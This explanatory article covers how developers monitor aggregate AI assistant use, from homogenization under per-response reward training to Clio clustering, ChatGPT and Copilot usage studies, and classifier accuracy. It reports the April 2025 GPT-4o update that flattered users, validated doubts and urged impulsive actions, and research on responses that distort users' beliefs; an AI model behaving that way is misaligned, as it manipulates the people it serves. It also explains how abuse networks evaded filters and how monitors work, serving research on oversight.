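# Privacy-preserving monitoring of AI assistant use and its population-level effects

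## Why comparing single responses misses effects on a population

Usage monitoring means analyzing samples of real conversations between people and an AI assistant and reporting results only for groups of conversations. A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads the conversations and summarizes the patterns in them. Analysts see only these patterns, not the conversations themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built for this purpose.

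Developers use monitoring to learn what people ask for and to catch misuse. It might also help show whether an assistant gradually changes its users, which is harder to determine. An aggregate effect is a change in a population of users that isn't visible in any single conversation. Researchers have worried most about two such effects.

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of words, ideas or choices across people. Suppose a hundred people each ask an assistant for a metaphor about time for a retirement speech. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave a similar request to 15 models, 50 times each, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. They also argue that the published evidence for sameness among models is weaker than it looks. A river is a good metaphor, and each speaker has reason to be pleased with it, so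 only someone who heard several of the speeches would notice the repetition.

Cumulative influence is a change in one person's beliefs, values or habits that builds up over many conversations. For example, someone might ask an assistant twice a week for a year to draft replies to difficult messages from a sister. Each draft may be kinder and clearer than what the person would have written, but by the end of the year the person finds it hard to write to her without help.

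Developers train assistants largely by scoring one response at a time. The arithmetic of this training keeps either change from showing up in the scores.

### From raters' choices to a trained assistant

Preference data are records of which of two or more responses a person preferred. For example, an assistant writes two responses to the same prompt (the text a user types), and a paid rater or an ordinary user picks the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists other forms of feedback, including demonstrations, numerical ratings and written critiques, but the standard method uses comparisons.

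A reward model turns these records into scores. It is a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

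The assistant then practices. It writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the goal as

average score − β × KL(assistant ‖ starting model)

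where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Training in 2026 draws on more than raters' choices. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's Model Spec, and whether users like them. Anthropic uses a constitution, a document about how Claude should act, to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Human feedback still plays a central part, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) in *Who's in Charge?*. Raters, written principles and tests of correctness can all be used to score one response to one prompt, and for effects on a population, where the score comes from matters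 less than the fact that it covers a single response.

### Averages and pairs

Training raises the expected reward, the average score over the responses an assistant might give. For one prompt it is

expected reward = Σ π(y) · r(y)

where π(y) is the probability of response y and the sum runs over all possible responses. Each term multiplies one probability by one score, which makes the total linear in the probabilities. If the assistant gives a response twice as often, that response contributes twice as much, and it makes no difference what other users are receiving.

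Variety across users has a different shape. Take two people who send the same prompt. The chance that they receive different responses is

variety = 1 − Σ π(y)²

Each probability is squared because a match requires both people to draw the same response. With only two possible answers, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, variety is 2p(1 − p). It is zero when everyone gets the same answer and highest at an even split.

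Expected reward over the same range is a straight line, so it is either highest at one end or flat. No pair of scores for A and B can therefore make the even split the single best result. Equal scores come closest, but they give an even split the same expected reward as giving everybody A.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, proved the general version for reinforcement learning, which includes this training. For any fixed reward, at least one of the best policies always does the same thing in the same situation, but for certain goals no such policy is best. Their example is entropy, a standard measure of how widely a set of probabilities spreads. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) builds on the same division, treating reward as a linear function of how often a system visits each state and diversity as a nonlinear one.

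The result applies only to variety among people whose prompts look alike, which per-response scores cannot protect. When prompts reveal something about the people who wrote them, ordinary scoring favors different answers for different people. For example, a vegetarian and a butcher who mention what they are when asking for dinner ideas should get different menus, and a reward model can score the menus accordingly.

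### A preference of 51%

Suppose two opening lines for a toast, A and B, are equally good by any sensible standard, but raters pick A 51% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that, with no penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scored answer. Slocum and colleagues derive a less extreme optimum with the penalty, in which each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by the share of raters who prefer it, with that share raised to the power 1/β. In the toast example, the starting model gives each line half the time, so the odds of A over B become (0.51/0.49) to the power 1/β. Those odds are about 1.5 to 1 when the penalty weight β is 0.1, and about 55 to 1 when it is 0.01.

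| Training | Share of users who get A | Chance that two users get different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0.50 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 60% | 0.48 |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 98% | 0.04 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0 |

At a weight of 0.01, then, if 51% of raters prefer A, training removes nearly all the variety in what users receive. At 0.1, the same preference reduces variety only slightly, but if 60% of raters prefer A, about 98% of users again get the same line. These figures describe the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach.

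Near-ties like this one also occur in practice. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgments on each comparison between answers to open-ended prompts. Raters often disagreed, and reward models tracked human ratings less well on the answers that divided them. Chance will also produce some leans. In 1,000 comparisons of two answers that people like equally, it typically moves the result by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the lean in the example.

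Each rater correctly judged which line was better, but the task did not include judging how many other people should hear it.

### The penalty and the diversity bonus

Developers can reply, largely correctly, that the KL penalty exists partly to prevent this kind of collapse, and that they can add a bonus for diversity if the penalty proves too weak. Unlike expected reward, the KL penalty is not linear in the response probabilities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that it amounts to an entropy bonus plus a pull toward the responses the starting model favored, and that any response the starting model could give keeps a nonzero probability. In the toast example, a weight of 0.1 preserves almost all the original variety.

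However, a probability above zero is a weak guarantee, since 2% satisfies it. Developers also usually keep the penalty's weight low, between 0.01 and 0.1 according to Slocum and colleagues. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains that the penalty must be weak for the assistant to improve substantially. But a penalty that weak has a strong effect only after the assistant's chance of producing the best responses has already shrunk exponentially. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a related problem when answers are either right or wrong. If the model cannot represent the ideal mixture of correct answers, a small weight can lead it to produce fewer and fewer of them.

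The penalty for moving away from the starting model also preserves any imbalance in that model's answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyzes the extreme case, in which the starting model already gives one of two answers 99% of the time. If raters are indifferent between the two, a penalty working exactly as intended keeps the optimum at 99%, and two users get different answers about one time in fifty.

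Researchers disagree about what causes the problem. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty, because one weight controls both closeness to the starting model and the spread of the responses. They give each its own weight. In the toast example, the assistant would match the raters' 51–49 split at one setting of the spread weight. In their experiments, however, quality began to fall at high settings, and intermediate settings worked best.

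In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute the collapse to training on expected reward. The training step for each answer is proportional to the answer's current probability, so when two answers are tied for best, the one the model already gives more often increases its lead. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard training method with an entropy bonus ended up mostly in one region. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the method spread across all four. The two diagnoses are compatible, since expected reward pushes the model toward one answer and a single weight is a crude way to counteract that.

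*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other methods for keeping responses varied, including DivPO, which keeps good but rare responses when developers select training data, and CRPO, which rewards novelty. These methods are consistent with the linearity argument. The reward that Sinha and colleagues use falls as a response becomes common, so it is no longer a fixed property of the response, and a developer has to look at many responses together to compute it.

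Varied responses don't guarantee that people will produce varied work. Entropy over exact wordings counts "time is a river" and "time flows like a river" as different responses, although speeches built on them would sound much the same. People also choose which suggestions to use. If an assistant offered every speaker ten metaphors and most kept the river, the speeches would converge even though the responses were diverse enough to earn any diversity bonus.

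### Changes in users over time

If a developer leaves an assistant unchanged for a year, its response probabilities for any given prompt stay the same. So do the penalty and the diversity bonus, which depend only on those probabilities. Over that year, the person who writes to a sister through the assistant may lose the habit of writing without it. Neither the penalty nor the bonus can measure this change, because neither includes anything about the person.

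A per-response score treats a user's hundredth request for a draft as though it came from a new user. Sharma and colleagues point out that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, and argue that small distortions can compound because someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that the distortion helped to create. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a higher potential for distorting their beliefs or choices.

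Written principles partly address this problem. A developer can instruct the model that ranks responses to favor drafts that leave some of the work to the user. Its scores then rely on a prediction, perhaps a good one, about how such responses affect users in the long run. Testing that prediction requires studying people after many conversations, because comparing more single drafts can't show whether it was correct.

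Fresh preference data may not help much either, because the raters can change along with everyone else. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. A group of people and one assistant try to estimate an unknown quantity. The assistant and the people learn from each other's beliefs, but each person treats the assistant's view as independent evidence even though it already includes their own. Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the assistant gives to each person, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the assistant. When n × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, the group has zero probability of settling on the truth. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1.

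The model omits conversation between people, and Qiu and colleagues name fact-checking as a counteracting force, so that threshold is not a forecast for real assistants. The model is useful here because it shows how approval can stop being an independent check, since raters who have come to share a view will tend to prefer responses that express it.

OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, partly with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a small trial with users, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28 because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed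 this behavior to paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

The episode only partly supports the argument. Flattery is visible in a single response, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, so testing single responses for flattery might well have caught the problem. A change that leaves every response looking fine would be harder to catch.

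### Evidence from real use

Evidence about a population has to come from observing a population. OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in how it collects and uses feedback, which requires some record of how people fare over time. Usage monitoring is one possible source of that record. Tamkin and colleagues present it as a complement to pre-release tests, which are limited to problems someone has already imagined. They used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that was producing spam and whose coordination was not visible in any single conversation.

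This kind of analysis works fairly well for homogenization, since analysts can compare the spread of topics or phrases across many users and dates. Cumulative influence is harder to study because analysts need to link several conversations to the same user to see change over time, and privacy rules tend to restrict such linking. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues, who worked with 1.5 million Claude conversations, could analyze each transcript only on its own.

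Linking conversations from the same user can reverse a conclusion about why use is changing. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that the user population shifted toward more complex tasks while individuals barely changed their habits. New users with different habits accounted for most of the shift. An analyst who couldn't tell which conversations came from the same user could easily have concluded that individuals were learning to use the assistant for more complex tasks.

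Researchers outside the companies mostly lack such records and often turn to WildChat, a public dataset of real chatbot conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected it by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. The 2024 release contains 1,039,785 conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024, from about 205,000 internet (IP) addresses. They span 68 languages, with roughly half of the turns in English. The team removed names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each IP address with a hashed code that lets researchers link conversations that probably came from the same user. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset, warns that the free chat service mainly attracted developers and others connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may have affected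 what they typed. Hicke and Tomlinson found that heavy, practiced users are overrepresented, and that much of the later traffic consists of identical templates that look like automated jobs. They also caution that a hashed address identifies a person far less reliably than the account logins and cookies available for Copilot.

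## How a system turns conversations into group patterns

The companies that run AI assistants have much fuller records of use than WildChat offers, and several now publish patterns from them. Anthropic has described its system in unusual detail, including the wording of its prompts. Tamkin and colleagues introduced the system as Clio in 2024, and Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026).

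An invented conversation helps show what each stage keeps. Tom, who lives in Duluth, gets a message from his sister Ruth saying she wants to sell their late father's house before winter. He pastes it into Claude and asks for a reply that refuses without starting a fight. Claude writes one, and Tom asks for a shorter version and sends it. He has asked for help with messages to Ruth about eighty times in the past year, each time in a new conversation.

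### From a conversation to a sentence

Clio starts with a random sample, which Anthropic has drawn in two ways. One method samples conversations directly, so each has an equal chance of being chosen. The other samples individual assistant responses and keeps only the most recent one from each conversation, which favors long conversations. For example, if one conversation in ten is a coding session with 20 responses and the other nine have two responses each, coding makes up 10% of the conversations but about 53% of the responses.

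Both methods sample conversations rather than people, so Tom's eighty conversations give him eighty chances to appear, while someone who tried Claude once has one. Tamkin and colleagues also left business customers out of their published results.

Analysts can narrow the sample first. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model judge whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, then ran Clio on those that did.

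The next stage extracts facets. A facet is a question that the system answers about every conversation, such as what task the user wants done. An ordinary program can answer some of these, like how many messages there are. A language model answers the others by reading the transcript. In 2024 this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model. The prompt contains the conversation and the question, with instructions to answer in English in at most two sentences. Other instructions are to assume neither good nor bad faith, to be specific about harmful topics, and to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. The prompt also includes the opening words of the answer ("The user's overall request for the assistant is to"), so that thousands of answers have the same form.

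For Tom's conversation, the model might finish that sentence with "draft a polite reply declining a sibling's request to sell a parent's house," which leaves out the names Ruth and Duluth. Other facets record that the conversation was in English, that the user sent two messages, and that the conversation scored 1 on a five-point scale of concern.

The analyst's question largely determines which details of a conversation are kept. If the analyst had asked how the user seemed to feel, Tom's conversation might have become a sentence about anxiety over a family conflict, and the next stage would have grouped it with different conversations. No question could have revealed his growing reliance on Claude, because the model reads one transcript without seeing the other seventy-nine.

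A model's summary of a conversation can be broadly right but change small details. In a WildChat example from Tamkin and colleagues, a user wanted a caption for a short video about why small businesses should use video marketing. The model's summary said the video was about digital marketing. The difference hardly matters for a list of common tasks, but it would matter to someone tracking interest in video.

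### From sentences to clusters

Clio uses a public model called all-mpnet-base-v2 to turn each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together, so Tom's sentence lands near one about apologizing to a brother and far from one about fixing a Python error. The model receives only the answer, so anything the facet left out can't affect the grouping.

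A method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k clusters, or groups of conversations with similar answers. It tries to make this total as small as possible:

total = Σ ‖xᵢ − μ(cᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding for conversation i, cᵢ is its cluster, and μ(cᵢ) is the cluster's center, which is the average of its embeddings. The double bars mean straight-line distance. The procedure starts with k centers and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its assigned embeddings and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Neither step can raise the total, so the procedure eventually stops, but different starting centers can produce different groups.

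If each embedding were one number instead of 768, four conversations might have the values 1, 2, 9 and 10. Grouping them into one cluster centered at 5.5 gives a total squared distance of 65. Two clusters, centered at 1.5 and 9.5, reduce the total to 1, and four clusters reduce it to zero. Extra clusters can always lower the total, so it can't be used to choose the number of clusters.

Anthropic sets k, which can be many thousands, according to the size of the dataset. It keeps the exact values secret because spammers could use them to work out how much they could do before their activity formed its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as continuous, so some of the borders between clusters are arbitrary. Tom's request could reasonably belong with family messages, polite refusals or disputes over inherited property, but k-means puts it in exactly one cluster.

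Clio discards any cluster that falls below a minimum size, measured in both conversations and separate accounts. If very few other people had made a request like Tom's, his message would probably be discarded at this step or end up in a loosely related cluster. The current system also merges some clusters that are too small to report, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), so a published cluster may combine separate activities.

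A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, names the clusters that remain. It receives 50 random answers from inside the cluster and the 50 outside answers closest to the cluster's center. The outside answers help make the name more specific. The model might name Tom's cluster "Help write messages" if it saw only that cluster, but comparing it with apologies to colleagues and complaints to landlords should lead the model to mention families. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, here perhaps "Help write difficult messages to family members."

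In a cluster of 2,000 conversations, Tom's sentence has a 2.5% chance of being among the 50 that the naming model receives, so the cluster's name will most likely come from other people's requests. Another model then checks each name and description for private details. This is one of several protections covered in a later section.

### The hierarchy and the map

Several thousand clusters are hard to make sense of as a single list, so Clio arranges them in levels. It embeds the cluster names and descriptions and uses k-means again to group the clusters into neighborhoods of about 40, because the full list may be too long for a model to read at once. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, also considering nearby clusters just outside it, and then merges duplicates across neighborhoods. It assigns each cluster to the best-fitting category, with the options in random order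 so that their position doesn't affect the choice. It then renames each category based on the clusters assigned to it. Clio repeats the procedure until the top level has few enough categories.

The number of categories shrinks by the same factor at each level:

factor = (top categories / base clusters)^(1 / (levels − 1))

With 1,000 base clusters, ten top categories and three levels, the factor is 0.1, which gives a middle level of 100.

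Each higher level leaves out more detail. The request for a video caption went into a base cluster called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics." The middle level was about social media content across platforms, and the top level was about digital marketing for businesses, which no longer shows that the user wanted only a caption. Tom's conversation might fall under difficult family messages, then personal correspondence, then writing help in general.

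Analysts can browse this structure as a tree or as a map. For the map, a method called UMAP reduces the 768 numbers to two coordinates while keeping neighbors together as far as possible. Analysts can color the clusters by size, growth or share of conversations in Spanish, and a side panel shows how a cluster divides by language or has changed over time. The map is only for exploration, and positions on it don't affect the counts.

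Tom's conversation remains only as one added to the size of a cluster and to the counts for English, short conversations and low concern. An analyst could learn that many people want help with hard messages to relatives and that such requests are becoming more common, but not that one of these people had asked eighty times.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, assuming an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Reading the conversations and answering one question about each cost $45.00, naming the clusters cost $3.75, and building the hierarchy cost $0.06. A person who spent one minute on each conversation would need about 42 forty-hour weeks.

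### What one million conversations contained

The main published run covered one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between October 17 and 24, 2024, all weighted equally. Web and mobile app development was the largest high-level category, at just over 10% of conversations. Categories involving writing, research and education each made up about 6% to 10%.

The lower levels contained thousands of narrower uses, some of which would be hard to predict. For example, people asked Claude to interpret dreams, act as Dungeon Master in tabletop role-playing games and model traffic flow.

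In a separate run on about 2.3 million conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared each language's share of a cluster with its share of the whole sample. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than average to be about elder care. But several clusters may describe the same activity, and another cluster about aging could have a different mix of languages, so the comparison is more useful for finding differences to investigate than for measuring them.

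The researchers also ran Clio on two public datasets. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a site for comparing models, more people were testing what the models could or would do. Coding was common in both, but either dataset would give a distorted idea of what people did with Claude.

### The spam network

In one safety run, Clio produced a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Asking for keywords is ordinary marketing work, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff examined the accounts, concluded they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

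The same approach exposed a group of accounts that used one elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their text enough to evade software that searches for matching strings, but Clio still grouped them because it compares meanings.

These cases are good evidence that pooled conversations can reveal something that no single conversation contains. They are weaker evidence about what privacy-preserving research can reveal, because the safety runs skip the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results back to accounts. A cluster this large would probably have passed the ordinary minimum, but an analyst without account records would have seen only that a surprising number of people wanted keywords on one topic, which could have been a passing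 trend.

A spam network is also easy to detect by clustering, since its members all ask for nearly the same thing. Tamkin and colleagues report the networks they caught but can't say how many they missed. Tom's growing reliance on Claude is much harder to detect, since nothing in the content of his conversations distinguishes them from other people's.

### OpenAI's fixed categories

Instead of open-ended clusters, a system can use a classifier, a model that sorts each conversation into categories fixed in advance. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applied five classifiers to the most widely used assistant.

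The main sample contained one randomly chosen message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. It covered logged-in users of consumer plans and excluded minors, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training. The results therefore provide little information about business accounts, and people who opt out may differ from those who don't.

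Had Tom used ChatGPT, the sample might have included his second message, a request to make the reply shorter. That means little by itself, so the classifier also receives up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation. Another model strips out personal details first. GPT-5-mini then reads the text and chooses from a list of labels for each of four questions:

- Is the message likely to be part of paid work?
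- Is the user asking for information or advice, having the assistant do a task, or just expressing something?
- Which of 24 topics does it belong to?
- Which of 332 work activities does it match in O*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks?

The larger GPT-5 assigns a fifth label, for whether the user's next message shows satisfaction with the response. Tom's message would probably be labeled as not work, "Doing," and personal writing or communication. He sent no further message, so his satisfaction would be unknown. The researchers see only the labels, not the text.

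Because the categories stay the same from month to month, Chatterji and colleagues could track each one's share of messages as usage grew rapidly. Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Technical help dropped from 12% to about 5%, possibly because programmers had moved to specialized tools. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, stayed near 29%.

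They also had exact counts of all messages, which show that work use grew even though its share of messages fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while other messages grew eightfold.

Some of the shares contradicted popular impressions. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, although a well-known survey of online posts had ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. Computer programming accounted for 4.2%, against roughly a third of work-related conversations with Claude. Chatterji and colleagues attribute that gap partly to different kinds of users and partly to the Claude figure's exclusion of conversations unrelated to any job. Because of such differences, percentages from different developers can't be compared directly.

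To find out why the work share had fallen, they grouped users by sign-up date. Newer groups used ChatGPT less for work than older ones, but most of the change happened within the groups. Hicke and Tomlinson saw the opposite pattern in Copilot, where new users accounted for most of a shift toward complex tasks. The two findings concern different products and measures, so they may both be right. Sign-up groups are also less informative than Hicke and Tomlinson's records of individuals, since a group's work share can fall because its members change their habits or because those who mainly used ChatGPT for work leave or send fewer messages.

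### Joining usage to facts about users

Conversations rarely reveal a user's education or occupation with certainty, so Chatterji and colleagues linked the usage of about 130,000 people to employment records that a vendor had compiled from public sources. They used a data clean room, a computing environment where two parties can run agreed calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records.

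A committee of six of the authors and then the data partner had to approve each calculation. Calculations could return results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the data contained 99 anesthesiologists, they would appear under a broader heading such as medical professionals or not at all. The vendor deleted its data when the study ended.

The researchers drew two samples of messages from these people. In the first, of 1.58 million messages, people who used ChatGPT more had more weight. That sample comes closer to describing total traffic, where a change in the habits of ordinary users could easily be missed. The second took at most six messages from each person, which keeps heavy users from dominating, so it comes closer to describing people.

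More educated users and those in well-paid professional jobs were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. The blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) quotes the study's figures for the work share, which was 37%, 46% and 48% at three successive levels of education. Open-ended clustering of the conversations alone could not have produced this comparison. But the 130,000 were people for whom public records existed, and Chatterji and colleagues warn that they may not represent all users.

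In a simpler link, the team compared users' first names with public lists of names and genders. They estimated that about 80% of active users had typically masculine names in the months after ChatGPT's launch, and 48% by June 2025.

### Comparable systems by late 2026

OpenAI has turned its one-time study into a regular series. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on October 26, covers a sample of messages from individual accounts between July 2024 and September 2026.

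Microsoft's approach resembles OpenAI's but adds a summary step before classification. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) extracted only a summary of each Copilot conversation and derived the topic and intent from the summary. GeekWire (2025) reports that machine classifiers assigned the labels and that the team excluded enterprise and school accounts. Health was the most common topic on phones at every hour, while work and technical questions dominated on desktop computers during business hours.

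Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) combined both methods in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*. They first used a classifier to separate work conversations from the rest. They then summarized the conversations, clustered the summaries, and assigned each cluster to a category in official US lists of occupations, work tasks and everyday activities. They discarded clusters with fewer than ten users.

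Official categories let Google compare AI use with how Americans spend their time. The share of AI use outside work that went to government services and civic obligations was almost twenty times their share of people's time. But since the model classifies whole clusters, a conversation in the wrong cluster gets that cluster's category. Iscenko and colleagues say their findings about narrow occupations and activities are less certain than those about broad groups.

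| Source | Sample | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million Claude.ai conversations | October 2024 | Open-ended clusters |
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million ChatGPT messages | May 2024 to June 2025 | Fixed categories |
| Costa-Gomes and Spielman | 37.5 million Copilot conversations | January to September 2025 | Fixed labels, from summaries |
| Iscenko and colleagues | 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products | April 2026 | Clusters, then official categories |

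Google researchers have also built Urania, a clustering system with a mathematical privacy guarantee. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* describes the system. A later section covers the detail and accuracy lost in providing that guarantee.

### Finding the unexpected and tracking a rate

Clustering is useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to ask about. A developer sorting conversations into 24 topics would have put the spam network's requests under writing or marketing, where they would have looked like everyone else's. When Anthropic released a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer, its staff had no reliable list of ways people might misuse it. They ran Clio on conversations in which Claude was operating a computer and used the results to refine their safeguards.

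Clusters can also show where a classifier goes wrong. Tamkin and colleagues compared the rate at which Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each cluster with the average concern score that Claude gave it. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with résumés, possibly because résumés are full of personal details. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The concern score comes from a model too, so a disagreement alone doesn't establish which of the two is wrong.

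Clusters are a poor tool for tracking a rate. Suppose that in both March and April, 2,000 of 100,000 sampled conversations are requests like Tom's. In March they form one cluster. In April, k-means splits them into 1,100 messages to siblings and 900 to parents. An analyst who compares the March cluster with its closest match in April sees a 45% drop, although people's behavior hasn't changed. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that differences in size may reflect randomness in the model's wording. The company also estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, and each of these conversations counts toward only one cluster.

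A classifier applies the same definition in both months. If it labels the conversations correctly, sampling error would typically change a 2% rate by only about 0.04 percentage points. But the definition stays the same only if the model and prompt do, so a developer that upgrades its classifier needs to run the new version on the old conversations too. With a fixed list of categories, a new kind of use may also go unnoticed under "Other" or inflate an existing category.

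A single system can use both clusters and fixed categories. Anthropic Insights clusters the answers to open-ended questions and counts the answers to multiple-choice ones. Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is with fixed categories, then using clusters to explore what each category contains. The reverse order makes sense when nobody knows what to look for. An analyst could notice the cluster of difficult family messages, write a yes-or-no question that defines it, and apply that question to a sample of conversations from every month. A rise in the rate of yes answers could still mean that more people were asking or that the same people were asking more often.

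## How accurate the measurements are

Every count in the previous section depends on a language model reading conversations correctly. Anthropic has tested this mainly for topics, with good results. There is much less evidence about how accurately a model judges an assistant's behavior or a user's feelings, and studying influence on users requires judgments of that kind.

### Topics

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on invented conversations whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower subjects within each one and write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without access to the categories, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

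Accuracy varied little by language, from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. It fell to 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's tendency to avoid such topics made both the test conversations and the summaries worse. Some categories also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

Real conversations are probably harder to sort than these test conversations, each of which Claude wrote around one narrow subject. Real users change the subject, use slang and paste in documents without explanation. Anthropic staff therefore also read 200 real conversations, which a small number of employees are allowed to do for limited purposes. They judged the summaries accurate for 93% of randomly chosen conversations and 98% of those that safety software had flagged. Most errors came from long conversations on several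 topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the most harmful one.

Staff also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these mistakes were minor, such as putting a request to analyze a stock in a cluster about business case studies.

An error rate of a few percent distorts the measured size of small categories much more than that of large ones. Suppose Clio misplaces 6% of conversations and they land at random in the other 19 categories. Each category then gains misplaced conversations equal to about 0.3% of the sample. A category with 5% of all conversations loses about as many as it gains, so its measured size is nearly right. A category with 0.1% would appear to be about four times its true size.

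### Behavior and feelings

In its August 2026 guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns against citing these accuracy figures to support clusters about Claude's behavior or users' emotions. The 2024 tests covered only topics, apart from a check on the five-point concern score. On the same 200 conversations, Claude's scores and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.84, so Claude put the conversations in much the same order as people did. But the correlation would be just as high if Claude rated everything one point too severely, so it can't show that a percentage based on these scores is accurate.

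Anthropic's guidance describes several ways in which clusters about behavior can mislead. One is that if a question demands an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even when it has no evidence. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes it, because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, if an analyst asked what was wrong with Claude's reply to Tom, the answer might be that Claude never asked why he opposed the sale. His conversation would then join a cluster about a failing, even though the reply did what he wanted. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first.

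Cluster names also tend to overstate harm. The model that names them is instructed to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior, which helps staff find abuse but makes ordinary conversations sound alarming. Legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice," and agreeing with a user can become "uncritical sycophancy." The name often reflects the most worrying conversations in the cluster, so a cluster of 5,000 conversations named "uncritical sycophancy" may contain fewer than 5,000 cases of it.

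Two problems from the previous section make this worse. Clusters change from run to run, so a worrying one may shrink or disappear in the next. In the roughly 10% of conversations that cover several topics, the summary tends to keep the most harmful request, so a long chat about recipes with one question about a dangerous drug might count only as a conversation about drugs.

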